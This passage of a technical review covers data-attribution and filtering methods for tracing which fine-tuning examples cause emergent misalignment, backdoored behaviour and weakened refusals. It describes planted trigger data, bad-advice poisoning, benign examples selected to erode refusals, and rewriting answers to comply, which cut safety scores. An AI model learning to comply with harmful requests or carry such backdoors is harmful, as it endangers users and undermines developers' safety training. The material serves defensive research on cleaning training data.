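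The planted examples caused the behaviour as a group. Models fine-tuned on clean data gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 11% of harmful requests, and models fine-tuned on the planted mixture did so at least 99% of the time. But this comparison does not show how much each planted example contributed. If 50 of the 250 harmful exchanges would have been enough, the test still counts the 200 redundant ones as correct answers. The backdoor test is also easy for any method that compares prompts, because every planted prompt and every test prompt contains the same trigger.

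A method's success at finding harmful training examples does not always match the effect of removing its top-ranked examples and retraining. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* shows this in a small experiment. The training set held 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest, and a new model was trained on the rest.

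| Method of removal | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe (a linear classifier on activations) | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |

EK-FAC removed slightly more of the bad advice than the activation method did, but the model trained on the remaining data was misaligned twice as often. With about 800 answers per model, the sampling error on the difference is around 1.4 points, so the 6-point gap is probably real unless the two training runs happened to differ a lot. EK-FAC's 1.8-point lead over random removal is small enough to be noise.

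### What a retraining test has to control

Deleting data removes its content and also shortens training. In the financial experiment, random removal lowered the misalignment rate by almost 5 points, even though the proportion of bad advice stayed the same. Most of EK-FAC's apparent 6.6-point improvement therefore came from training on less data. A retraining test needs a control that removes the same number of examples at random.

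The test also needs a cheaper method for comparison. Computing influence scores can take hours on an expensive processor, whereas for a few dollars a classifier or an LLM judge can read the examples and rate how harmful they look. If removing the examples rated most harmful works just as well as removing those with the highest influence scores, using gradients has not improved the selection.

The test also needs several seeds. At a misalignment rate near 45%, averaging over 12 models with 440 answers each reduces the sampling error from 2.4 points for a single model to 0.7. Averaging also reduces the effect of differences between training runs.

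Removing examples also reduces the number of training steps, so the effect of shorter training needs a separate check. A dataset of 5,900 examples in batches of 16 gives 369 updates, and removing a fifth of it leaves 295. Researchers usually repeat some of the remaining examples until the runs are equally long. If the data mixes good and bad examples, this shows the model the remaining bad ones more often and partly undoes the deletion. Running the test both with and without the repeats is safest.

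A test needs held-out groups of training data as well as held-out prompts, as Epifano (2026) found in *Correct, Don't Delete*. His training set combined 6,849 examples of bad medical advice with as many ordinary conversations. He deleted groups of 685 examples, retrained Qwen2.5-14B after each deletion, and measured how the probability of 71 misaligned answers changed. The best influence score had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the measured changes on the ten groups used to choose a method, but −0.05 on 20 new groups drawn at random.

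The first figure made the influence scores look too good. Six of the ten groups were slices of an earlier gradient ranking, so they differed sharply from one another, and Epifano had also used them to choose the damping. The second figure is weak evidence against the scores, because the 20 groups were nearly alike and there was little to predict. A random group of 685 examples contains about 342 bad ones, give or take 13. Even the true labels of the bad examples had a correlation of only 0.04. A more powerful test fixes the ranking first, then removes the examples at the top and bottom in separate runs. If the scores are right, the behaviour should weaken in one run and strengthen in the other.

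For the 1,500 face examples, such a test would compare training on the full data with training on five versions that each leave out 300 examples: the most influential, the least influential, a random selection, those a classifier rates most harmful, and those it rates least harmful. Training on all six datasets with 12 seeds each would take 72 runs, compared with 18,012 for leave-one-out retraining with the same seeds.

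### The unequal effect of bad advice

Paulo and colleagues used nearly this design. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B for one pass on each of three datasets of 5,900 examples, with bad advice about careers, cars and education. For a comparison method that needs little compute, they used WildGuard, an open classifier of harmful requests and answers. It labelled all the bad advice unsafe, so they ranked the examples by the probability it gave to that label. The results for career advice were as follows.

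| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The two ends of the influence ranking differ by almost 15 points, far more than the sampling error. The other two datasets gave the same order, and equalising the number of updates changed almost nothing. Selecting examples by length or training loss instead of influence had little or no effect.

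The removal did not fix the model, which still gave misaligned answers 40% of the time because the remaining 4,720 examples were all bad advice. When every example reinforces the same behaviour, a ranking can show which ones contribute most, but deleting a fifth of them will not stop the model from learning that behaviour.

A model trained only on the least influential fifth of the examples still became misaligned, even though removing that fifth from the full dataset made misalignment worse. Both results are possible because removal measures what an example adds to the rest of the data. Some of the lowest-ranked answers, like the one recommending an introductory Scrum course, are merely unhelpful. When mixed with worse advice, they probably make the model's answers milder.

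Small subsets gave larger differences. Training on 5% of the examples, about 295, produced misalignment rates from 20% to 60%, depending on the selection. A random 5% gave a slightly higher rate than the full dataset. Training on 1%, or 59 examples, caused little misalignment at first, but that run made only four updates, and the learning rate was still rising for the first ten. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the examples to match the length of the full run, the most influential 1% produced most of the misalignment of the full dataset, and the least influential 1% produced hardly any. The number of updates therefore changed the conclusion about the 1% subsets, though it had made no difference when a fifth of the data was removed.

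Results from the top and bottom of a ranking don't show whether it separates the examples in between. To check this, Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples by influence, split them into ten equal bins and trained separate models on each bin. The misalignment rate declined across the whole range, though not at every step. The rate for the top bin was about 20 points above that for a random tenth of the data, and the rate for the bottom bin was about 20 points below it. The rate also declined across WildGuard's ranking, but mostly less steeply.

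Part of the difference may reflect how well each model learned to give bad career advice, rather than a separate effect of the examples on broad misalignment. Models trained on the full dataset gave bad career advice about 95% of the time, and those trained on the least influential fifth did so slightly less than 80% of the time. Some examples may rank highly because they teach bad career advice more efficiently, which then leads to the broader misbehaviour. An investigator could separate the two effects by comparing models that had learned the narrow task equally well.

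### Scores from one model, data for another

Paulo and colleagues repeated the removal test on ten models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In every case, the model behaved better after removing the most influential fifth of the data than after removing the least influential fifth. This gap was usually larger than the gap for WildGuard.

The models' scores agreed only partly on which examples these were. The rank correlations between most models' scores were between 0.3 and 0.6 for advice about cars, but some were negative for careers and education. Filtering OLMo's training data with another model's scores still helped, but generally less than using OLMo's own. Models from the same family did not reliably produce similar rankings. Within Qwen 2.5, the 14-billion-parameter model's scores worked best on the 7-billion-parameter model, but even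 there they produced only about half the gap that the smaller model's own scores did.

An example's influence therefore depends on the model as well as on the text. This may be why wrongness and overconfidence explained only part of the ranking, and why ratings of subtlety, potential harm and the user's vulnerability did not explain the rest. No property of the text alone could fully explain rankings that differ between models. A combination of properties, or a property that nobody has rated, might explain what the rankings share.

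### When half the data is harmless

A classifier of harmful text has little to separate in a uniformly bad dataset, so Paulo and colleagues also trained on a mixture of half bad and half good advice. WildGuard identified the bad half almost perfectly, with an AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen bad example ranks above a randomly chosen good one) of 0.9998. EK-FAC's AUC was 0.9171, so it ordered about one in twelve of these pairs wrongly. Yet removing EK-FAC's top fifth left slightly less misalignment than removing WildGuard's top fifth, and removing EK-FAC's bottom fifth left slightly more than removing WildGuard's.

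All of WildGuard's top fifth was bad advice, compared with 96% of EK-FAC's. After removal, 37.5% of the remaining data was bad advice for WildGuard and 38.5% for EK-FAC. Because these proportions were so close, the result depended on which bad examples each method removed, and EK-FAC seems to have removed the ones that contributed more to misalignment. The difference in misalignment was small, so the result is evidence that labelling accuracy is not all that matters, but weaker evidence that influence functions make the better filter.

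In the financial experiment, the LLM judge easily beat EK-FAC. The number of examples removed equalled the number of bad examples, so an accurate judge could remove nearly all the bad ones, and the differences among them hardly mattered. Paulo and colleagues removed a fifth of a dataset that was half bad, so each method had to select from the bad examples. An investigator who can delete everything that looks harmful should probably use a judge. Influence scores are more useful when only some of the bad data can be removed, or when the harmful examples do not look harmful.

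Kowal and colleagues tested both situations with four datasets. Half of each dataset was benign, and the other half contained one kind of flawed data, which was extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong answers to school maths problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B and had an LLM judge score the models' answers from 0 to 100 for how "evil" or how sycophantic they were. They then ranked the training examples by influence with each of four methods, removed the most or the least influential ones, and retrained.

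For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence changed the behaviour most on all four datasets. The quick vector methods beat the ordinary influence function on the opinions and medical advice datasets. The maths mistakes, such as a miscount of hair clips sold, contain nothing malicious for a malice vector to detect. On that dataset, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely, and Projection Difference also became less reliable than the gradient-based methods.

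For sycophancy in Qwen, Projection Difference did best on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that subtracting the model's own answer helped because the model was already somewhat sycophantic before fine-tuning, with a score of about 5%.

A model trained on the whole insecure-code dataset had an evil score of about 1%, while one trained on only a small subset selected by influence scored about ten times as high. A removal test could not have revealed this, because a score of 1% can hardly fall. When a dataset seems harmless as a whole, training on only the top-ranked examples is therefore more informative than removing them.

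This does not show that the selected examples were unusually effective at causing misalignment. Half of the full dataset was benign, and a good selection leaves out most of that half, so some of the increase may come from the higher proportion of insecure code. The right comparison would be a random subset of the insecure half. The effect also depends on the model, since Llama did not become misaligned at all after training on this dataset.

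Kowal and colleagues also removed whole groups of examples that shared sparse-autoencoder features. Choosing the groups with Concept Influence again had a stronger effect than choosing them with the ordinary influence function, mainly when between a quarter and four fifths of the data was removed. When more than half was removed, Concept Influence had also identified more of the flawed examples, which accounts for part of its advantage.

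### Masking single tokens

Deleting an example removes all of its text, including the harmless parts. *TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) instead keeps the text and masks some tokens, excluding them from the training loss. A masked token still serves as context for later tokens, but the model isn't trained to predict it.

They started from a public Llama 3.1 8B model that others had fine-tuned on bad medical advice. For each of 409,330 answer tokens, they compared the log-probability before and after that fine-tuning:

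score = log p(token, after) − log p(token, before).

Computing the score requires no gradients. It measures how much fine-tuning on all the data raised a token's probability, so it is not an influence score and does not predict what would happen without that token. The top 5% of tokens accounted for 32% of the total increase. High-scoring tokens were often words of assurance, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", and rarely medical terms.

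Masud and Parvez then fine-tuned smaller models on the same 6,849 examples, masking either the top 40% of tokens or a random 40%.

| Training | Misaligned answers, Llama 3.2 1B | Misaligned answers, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% masked | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Top 40% masked | 0.4% | 0.1% |

For Llama, misaligned answers fell from 69 to 3 out of 800. Each condition had only one seed, but a difference this large between the two masks is unlikely to be due to chance.

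It is less clear why the mask worked. Scores tend to be higher for tokens to which the original model gave low probability (rank correlation 0.68), and these tokens have large losses. The top mask therefore removed much more of the training signal than the random mask, although both covered the same number of tokens. The model's perplexity on unseen bad advice, which measures how badly it predicts the text, was 12.5 with the top mask and 6.3 without a mask. The masked model had learned the bad advice less well, which may partly explain why the mask prevented misalignment. Masud and Parvez point out that its predictions worsened much less on medical terms than on words of assurance. A random mask that removed the same amount of loss would be a stricter control.

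The preference for confident language is also less general than the effect of the mask. In Llama, it persisted among tokens to which the original model assigned equal probability, but in Qwen it mostly disappeared. Still, the preference is consistent with the correlation Paulo and colleagues found between influence and overconfidence.

If the harmful signal lies in phrases that recur throughout a dataset, deleting whole examples is a poor way to remove it, because the remaining examples contain the same phrases. A removal test can then show a small effect even when the data is entirely responsible for the behaviour.

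### Rewriting answers

An investigator can also keep a prompt and replace its answer. Luo and colleagues, in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared this with deleting the same examples. The main behaviour they studied was abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank 64,000 general instruction examples by their influence on abstention and took the 1,600 highest and the 1,600 lowest. In separate training runs on four models, they deleted one of these sets, doubled its weight, or replaced its answers with stock phrases declining or agreeing to help. They applied the same changes to random sets and kept the order of the training data fixed.

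Neither deleting examples nor giving them extra weight had a reliable effect on abstention. Some changes moved it in the wrong direction, and larger weights or larger sets did not help. Replacing the answers with refusals worked much better. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

| Model | Original data | Random answers replaced | Highest-scoring answers replaced | Lowest-scoring answers replaced |
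|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

The influence score predicts the effect of changing an example's weight, so the failure of deletion and upweighting is direct evidence against the ranking. The success of rewriting answers cannot offset this evidence, because a new answer has a new gradient that the old score did not account for. When Luo and colleagues recomputed the scores with the new answers, the scores of the lowest-scoring examples changed sign.

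Rewriting answers and retraining showed that the ranking found prompts where a new answer has an unusually large effect on abstention. These prompts appeared at both ends of the ranking, and ranking by the absolute value of the score also worked well. On OLMo2-1B, EK-FAC found better prompts than TRAK, gradient similarity or training loss did. A probe for unanswerable questions found examples that were good for teaching the model to answer anyway but poor for teaching it to abstain, probably because many of them already contained a refusal.

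The failure of deletion here is compatible with the result for bad advice. Paulo and colleagues removed 20% of a narrow dataset and averaged over 12 models. Luo and colleagues removed 2.5%, or at most 5%, of a broad dataset, which left tens of thousands of examples that could have much the same effect. Fixing the data order removes one source of noise, but the result might differ in another order.

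Rewriting examples can also have such a strong effect that it hardly matters which ones are chosen. In a second experiment, on safety refusals, Luo and colleagues replaced 1,600 answers with phrases such as a promise to comply. On one set of harmful requests, the safety score of OLMo2-7B fell from 79% to 33% when they chose the examples by influence and to 35% when they chose them at random. The choice mattered more on another set, HarmBench, where the score fell from 84% to 42% with influence and to 63% with random selection. Anyone who rewrites only the top-ranked examples, without a random control, could easily mistake the effect of the new text for an effect of the ranking.

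Epifano chose some of the bad medical answers at random, without using an influence ranking, and either deleted them or had another model correct them. Each condition used the same number of updates and three seeds. With the training data unchanged, 28.5% of the model's answers were misaligned.

| Share of the bad answers changed | Misaligned after deletion | Misaligned after correction |
|---|---|---|
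| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

In this design, correction adds good advice and also reduces the model's exposure to bad advice more than deletion does. Because the runs were equally long, deleting a quarter of the bad answers meant repeating some of the other examples, so the model saw only about 14% fewer bad answers instead of 25% fewer. The added good advice matters too. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad answers and added the same number of correct answers to new medical questions, the rate was 23.1%, about halfway between the rates for deletion and correction. Rewording bad answers without correcting them brought no clear benefit.

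Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, found a similar contrast in a Gemini model. Replacing the answers to a few prompts removed two of three unwanted traits, while dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The corresponding change in preference data is to swap which of two answers is labelled as better, as Goodfire did with the 30,000 top-ranked pairs.

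Epifano's influence ranking did not help choose which training answers to correct. Correcting its top 685 examples left 25.1% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with 24.8% for 685 bad answers picked at random and 22.3% for those that an LLM judge rated most harmful. Its top 685 included 159 ordinary conversations, which contained no bad advice to correct. The ranking's target, φ, was also narrow, because 67 of the 71 misaligned answers used to define it were replies to a single question about gender roles.

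## Finding harmful examples in ordinary post-training data

In most of the experiments so far, the investigators knew which examples were bad because they had planted them. A developer preparing a real fine-tuning set has no such labels. The set may hold close to a million conversations, maths problems, pieces of code and safety examples from many sources, and the examples that do damage may look harmless. Deleting a large part of the set can also make the model worse at the tasks it was meant to learn. The experiments below all used text.

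### How harmless data weakens refusals

The best-studied damage from ordinary data is that models refuse fewer harmful requests. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which He, Xia and Henderson used gradients to pick 100 benign examples and fine-tuned a model on them alone. Attempts to get harmful answers from the model then succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples. Lists, bullet points and maths questions were overrepresented among the chosen examples. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) reports that examples with this effect are hard to identify from their surface features.

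Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, studied how benign fine-tuning makes Llama3-8B more likely to answer harmful prompts. They computed one direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts, and another that separates compliant answers from refusals. The two directions were almost perpendicular in the middle layers. Benign fine-tuning moved the activations on harmful prompts far towards compliance but only slightly towards "harmless", and harmful and harmless prompts remained easy to tell apart. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises a harmful request but has become more likely to answer it. Their evidence shows that the activations still contain information about whether a prompt is harmful, but not that the model still uses it.

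One filter scores each training example by how far it shifts the activations along the compliance direction. It measures this shift at the layer where the activations for compliant answers and refusals differ most, relative to the spread within each group. Open-ended questions with long answers tended to score as the riskiest.

If this account is right, the harmful examples can't be cleanly separated from the useful ones. Instruction data is supposed to teach a model to answer promptly and fully, so a filter that removes every example that encourages compliance would also remove much of what makes the model helpful.

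### Moderation classifiers and their rivals

The usual tool for cleaning a dataset is a moderation classifier such as WildGuard or Llama Guard. Pan and colleagues developed their attribution filter, DABUF, as an alternative. They object that moderation classifiers cover a fixed list of harms, need new labelled data for anything outside it, and classify examples by their content rather than their effect on training. In their relabelled biographies, for example, "Nurse" is not an unsafe answer, so a moderation classifier would not be expected to flag it even when the biography describes a physician.

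Classifiers do better on openly harmful text than this argument implies. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and measured how well various methods recovered them. They then repeated the test with safe refusals of harmful requests added to the ordinary data. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over three sources of unsafe examples.

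| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Activation similarity, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Gradient similarity (cosine), Llama 3.1 8B | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| EK-FAC, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.609 | 0.334 |

The refusals hardly affected the classifiers, but the attribution methods wrongly flagged a large share of them as harmful. A refusal and a harmful answer can follow nearly the same prompt, and this overlap raises their similarity scores. Real post-training sets usually contain many refusals, so the right-hand column is more realistic. A developer who deleted the examples ranked highest by attribution would also delete some that teach the model to refuse.

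A later version of DABUF, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, attributes part of the difficulty to the target texts, which mix harmful and neutral content. Pan and colleagues had measured the same problem with words like "and" and "the".

### Gradients for a million examples

Reddy and colleagues wanted a gradient-based filter fast enough for a complete post-training set. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, starts from LoRIF, which Li, Le and colleagues designed to make gradients small enough to store. In each layer, LoRIF uses random projection to shorten every token's output gradient and input activation to 32 numbers each, so the layer's gradient becomes a 32 by 32 matrix. It then approximates that matrix by a single product uvᵀ, which takes 64 numbers to store instead of 1,024. The similarity between two examples is

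Σₗ (uₗ · u′ₗ)(vₗ · v′ₗ),

where l runs over the layers. This equals the dot product of the two approximated gradients, and computing it does not require rebuilding them.

SimpleLoRIF drops LoRIF's curvature correction and takes gradients only from the last four transformer blocks. Backpropagation starts at the output, so it can stop after those four blocks. This saves most of its computation, which is normally about twice that of the forward pass. Using Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model, Reddy and colleagues processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a popular open fine-tuning set, in 61 minutes on eight H100 processors. At $2.50 per processor-hour, this costs about $20.

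They say they can leave out the curvature because they need only a ranking, but curvature can reverse a ranking, as it did for examples A and B in the two-parameter calculation. They also chose four blocks based on a test with maths data, which used the gradients to predict which questions a model would newly answer correctly after training. Four blocks gave an AUC of 0.684, two gave 0.65, and six or eight added little. Grosse and colleagues had found the more abstract connections in the middle layers, so a setting that works for maths might miss some of what matters for safety. The case for SimpleLoRIF therefore depends on retraining experiments.

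### Insecure code as a trial

Before filtering Tulu 3, Reddy and colleagues tried the method on emergent misalignment. They used two models, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, that others had fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They asked each model non-coding questions and kept the answers that another model judged clearly misaligned. They scored the 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 matched secure ones by their average gradient similarity to those answers.

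The AUC was 0.865 for Mistral and 0.604 for Qwen, the latter not far above chance. With the original models, before the insecure-code training, it was 0.431 and 0.552. The score could not have screened out the insecure code in advance, because it separated the two sets only after the models had been trained on that code.

Even the Mistral result has another possible explanation. The fine-tuned model had trained on the insecure examples but not the secure ones, and it had written the misaligned answers itself. It should therefore predict both the insecure examples and the misaligned answers well, which could make their gradients similar regardless of content. Using the same model's harmless answers as the target would show how much of the 0.865 depends on harmful content.

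The score was also unstable. When Reddy and colleagues used the fine-tuned Qwen to score the code against Mistral's misaligned answers instead of its own, the AUC fell to 0.247, where chance is about 0.5. The score therefore ranked secure code above insecure code about three times out of four. The fine-tuned Mistral still reached an AUC of 0.832 with Qwen's answers.

### Building and testing SafeTulu

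To filter the full Tulu 3 dataset, Reddy and colleagues clustered 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a public collection of safe and unsafe replies, and scored each Tulu 3 example by its similarity to the nearest cluster. They deleted the highest-scoring 20%, about 188,000 examples, to produce SafeTulu. They trained four models on SafeTulu, with three seeds each, and did the same with the full dataset and with three versions that had 20% deleted by other methods. The first method deleted examples at random, the second used Qwen 3 8B to judge how safe each example was, and the third was He and colleagues' gradient method, which subtracts an example's similarity to refusals from its similarity to harmful answers.

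The main safety test used adversarial prompts, which are harmful requests altered to get past a model's refusals. The table gives the percentage that succeeded.

| Model | Full data | Random | LLM judge | He and colleagues' method | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
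| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

SafeTulu did best on every model. It also did best on a second test that spread the harmful request over a conversation, where it lowered the success rate by 3 to 7 points. The advertised reduction of "up to 22%" is relative and corresponds to Qwen's drop from 47.7 to 37.0. For OLMo and the larger Llama, SafeTulu's lead over the judge is small compared with the variation between seeds. Still, examples chosen with a 0.6-billion-parameter model improved models from three families, including one more than ten times its size.

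This is surprising because Paulo and colleagues found that influence rankings for bad advice transferred only partly between models. Reddy and colleagues suggest that a general loss of safety is a simpler signal than the link between insecure code and unrelated misbehaviour.

The capability results are reassuring, but the small models provide little evidence. They scored between 19% and 28% on a test of medical knowledge, about what guessing would give, so filtering could hardly have lowered their scores. The 8-billion-parameter Llama is more informative. With SafeTulu, it scored 67.5% on school maths (68.5% with the full data), 41.7% on harder maths (40.0%) and 45.9% on medicine (45.1%). It also refused harmless requests slightly less often than with the full data, so the safety gain did not come from refusing everything.

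### Why the judge stopped helping

Reddy and colleagues varied the share of data removed for Llama 3.2 1B. The table again gives the success rate of adversarial prompts.

| Share removed | LLM judge | SimpleLoRIF |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| 5% | 36.3 | 35.0 |
| 10% | 35.0 | 33.7 |
| 20% | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| 40% | 43.0 | 39.0 |

Reddy and colleagues interpret this as evidence that gradients find a larger pool of harmful examples than a judge can, but the judge's scoring method suggests that the comparison supports gradients less strongly. The judge gave each example a whole number from 0 to 5, and ties at the cut-off were broken at random. At the 20% setting, it removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven different subsets, including maths, code and tables. They attribute this even rate to the judge looking only at surface content, but random tie-breaking among examples with the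 same score would produce the same pattern.

If that is the explanation, only about 5% of Tulu 3 scored above the tie, and nearly three quarters of the judge's deletions at the 20% setting were random. That would explain why its result there, 39.0, is close to the 40.0 for random removal. At 5%, where the judge's scores probably still determined which examples were deleted, it did about as well as the gradients, within the error. The judge's rubric also penalised swearing, adult themes and financial advice without a disclaimer, none of which is obviously connected with refusals. Reddy and colleagues have shown that SimpleLoRIF beats random removal and ranks examples usefully well beyond the overtly unsafe ones. A judge with a finer scale, asked how strongly an example encourages compliance, might close part of the gap.

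Both filters did harm when they removed 40% of the data, perhaps partly because they were removing safety training. Even at 20%, SimpleLoRIF had deleted 39% of WildJailbreak and 41% of WildGuardMix, two subsets built around harmful requests. One of the deleted examples is a single-sentence refusal, the kind of mistake Jiao and colleagues had observed. Oddly, the models still became safer. The method from He and colleagues should protect refusals, because it subtracts the similarity to them, yet it did worse. That method also pooled its targets into one average instead of clusters, so the comparison does not settle whether protecting refusals would help.

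### Tool failures and word problems

To see what SimpleLoRIF had removed, Reddy and colleagues compared the words in deleted and retained examples within each subset. In NuminaMath, where answers include Python code and its output, deleted examples were 1.7 times as likely to contain an error message from a failed run. In another subset, requests to write a simple Python function were more common among deleted examples by a similar factor. Among maths problems, the filter tended to delete stories in which quantities change through a series of everyday events, and to keep problems solved with explicit algebra. It deleted English conversations more often than those in other languages, although earlier work had linked non-English fine-tuning to weaker safety.

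Reddy and colleagues propose that direct answers reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, which would fit the mechanism in DataShield. Length does not explain the pattern, since deleted examples were clearly shorter in only six of eleven large subsets. The paper calls these patterns "suggestive rather than established", and the deletion rates support that caution. The filter deleted only 7.9% of NuminaMath. It deleted examples with error messages 1.7 times as often, but that is about 13% of them, which is below the 20% deleted from Tulu 3 as a whole. Tool failures therefore stand out among maths solutions but not in the full dataset. The two subsets of word problems, with 17% and 19% deleted, do not stand out either.

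Nobody has yet removed only the failed runs and retrained the model, so the idea that they weaken refusals is still a hypothesis. A developer who wants a model to recover from its own coding errors would have good reason to keep them.

### Preference data and behaviours nobody asked about

Xiao and Aranguri at Goodfire studied an existing problem in OLMo 2 7B, its compliance with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction. For one such request, the compliance rate rose from 0% to 95% during preference training. In the pairs at the top of their activation ranking, the answer marked as better complied with an offensive request and the one marked as worse refused.

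GPT-4o had produced the labels by grading answers from a pool of 20 models. Xiao and Aranguri changed the data in three ways, repeated the preference training, and tested the resulting models on the 120 prompts from real users.

| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Delete the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the two labels in those pairs | 78% |
| Delete every pair with an answer from the four worst source models | 84% |

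The activation ranking beat an LLM judge and a gradient method at 30,000 pairs, but both did better than it at the smallest size tested, a few thousand pairs. Deleting pairs left maths and instruction-following scores roughly unchanged. Swapping their labels slightly lowered maths scores, and both changes made the model a little more likely to refuse harmless requests.

The 84% is not directly comparable with the 63%. If the 20 source models contributed equally, about 37% of all pairs would include an answer from at least one of any given four models, whereas 30,000 pairs are 8% of the total. Xiao and Aranguri also ranked the source models in four ways, each of which gave a different set of four, and they learned which set was best only after retraining. The result is still practical, because a developer can replace a bad source of answers more easily than review hundreds of thousands of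 pairs.

They also looked for unwanted behaviours without specifying one in advance. For a random sample of user prompts, they computed the difference in activations between the model's answers before and after preference training. They computed the corresponding difference for a random sample of training pairs, measured the similarity of every prompt to every pair, and grouped the rows and columns of the table. Some groups reflected harmless changes, such as new formatting and longer greetings. Two contained harmful requests that the model refused before preference training and answered afterwards. The matching training pairs rewarded compliance in one of these groups and refusal in the other, so the model had learned to comply even though the dataset rewarded both behaviours.

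A person still has to read the groups and notice that one is a problem. Xiao and Aranguri do not claim that clustering alone would have revealed the role of the formatting instruction, because the groups mixed prompts with and without such an instruction.

### Keeping only the safest few per cent

Filtering can also mean selecting which examples to keep. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a base model with little instruction-following training, on the English part of OpenAssistant. People wrote these conversations, and 2% to 3% of them are toxic. An LLM judge again rated how "evil" the trained models' answers were, and MTBench measured how well the models followed instructions over several turns.

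| Training data | "Evil" score | MTBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.5 | 38 |
| All of OpenAssistant | 2.3 | 67 |
| Safest 5% according to Vector Filter | 0.8 | 67 |

Vector Filter, the fastest of the paper's methods, preserved the whole gain in capability and avoided most of the rise in the "evil" score. It did better than influence functions and Concept Influence, probably because the malice in toxic conversations is obvious.

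The improvement was small, at 1.5 points on a scale of 100, and some of it may have come simply from training on a twentieth of the data. A few hundred or a few thousand good conversations can teach a base model to behave like an assistant, so 95% of OpenAssistant wasn't needed for MTBench. The same cut to a dataset meant to teach medicine or programming would probably do much more harm.

### Behaviours that filtering leaves in place

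*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports much less encouraging results from experiments that went beyond the planted financial advice. The main experiment used 25,000 ordinary examples from the post-training data of OLMo 3 7B and tested seven behaviours, including bold formatting, a liberal lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, the researchers removed the top 10% or 25% of examples, as ranked by a judge, a probe, activations or EK-FAC, and retrained the model. Targeted removal did no better than random removal for nearly every behaviour.

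Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words like "feelings" or "concern", so a 10% cut was more than large enough to remove them all, but the model kept using the phrase. Removing bold type from every training example did not reduce the share of answers that used it. Training on coding problems alone brought out most of the behaviours. Most likely, the model had already learned them before this stage as part of an assistant's manner, and almost any assistant data was enough to bring them out.

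Refusal was the exception. Coding data alone did not increase it, a judge or a probe could find the examples responsible, and adding those examples to the coding data brought the increase back. The successes with Tulu 3 and with OLMo 2's preference data also concerned refusals, so they give little reason to expect the same filters to remove sycophancy or political bias from a general post-training set. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test such behaviours.

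### Choosing a filter and a cut-off

As with the planted data, a moderation classifier or an LLM judge is enough when the harm is visible in the text and the developer can accept deleting everything it flags. Such a filter also works better on datasets full of refusals. The judge needs a rubric written for the specific behaviour and a scale fine enough to avoid giving many examples the same score. Its price may become the main obstacle for a million examples. Scoring them at the rate Xiao and Aranguri paid would cost roughly $1,300, compared with tens of dollars for SimpleLoRIF or an activation vector.

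Gradient-based attribution is worth adding when the behaviour persists after all the flagged examples are removed, or when the suspected examples look like ordinary helpful responses. Removing the top-ranked examples and retraining must still reduce the behaviour more than removing the same number of random examples.

No fixed percentage is right for every dataset. For Llama 3.2 1B, 20% was the best of the settings tried and 40% undid the gain, so a developer should try several cut-offs and expect the benefit to reverse when the percentage is too high. Retraining was the largest expense in the OLMo 3 experiments. SafeTulu transferred between models, which suggests trying the cut-offs on a small model first, then confirming the chosen one on the model to be released. Capability tests should be ones where the model scores well above chance, and they should include harmless requests that it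 might wrongly refuse.

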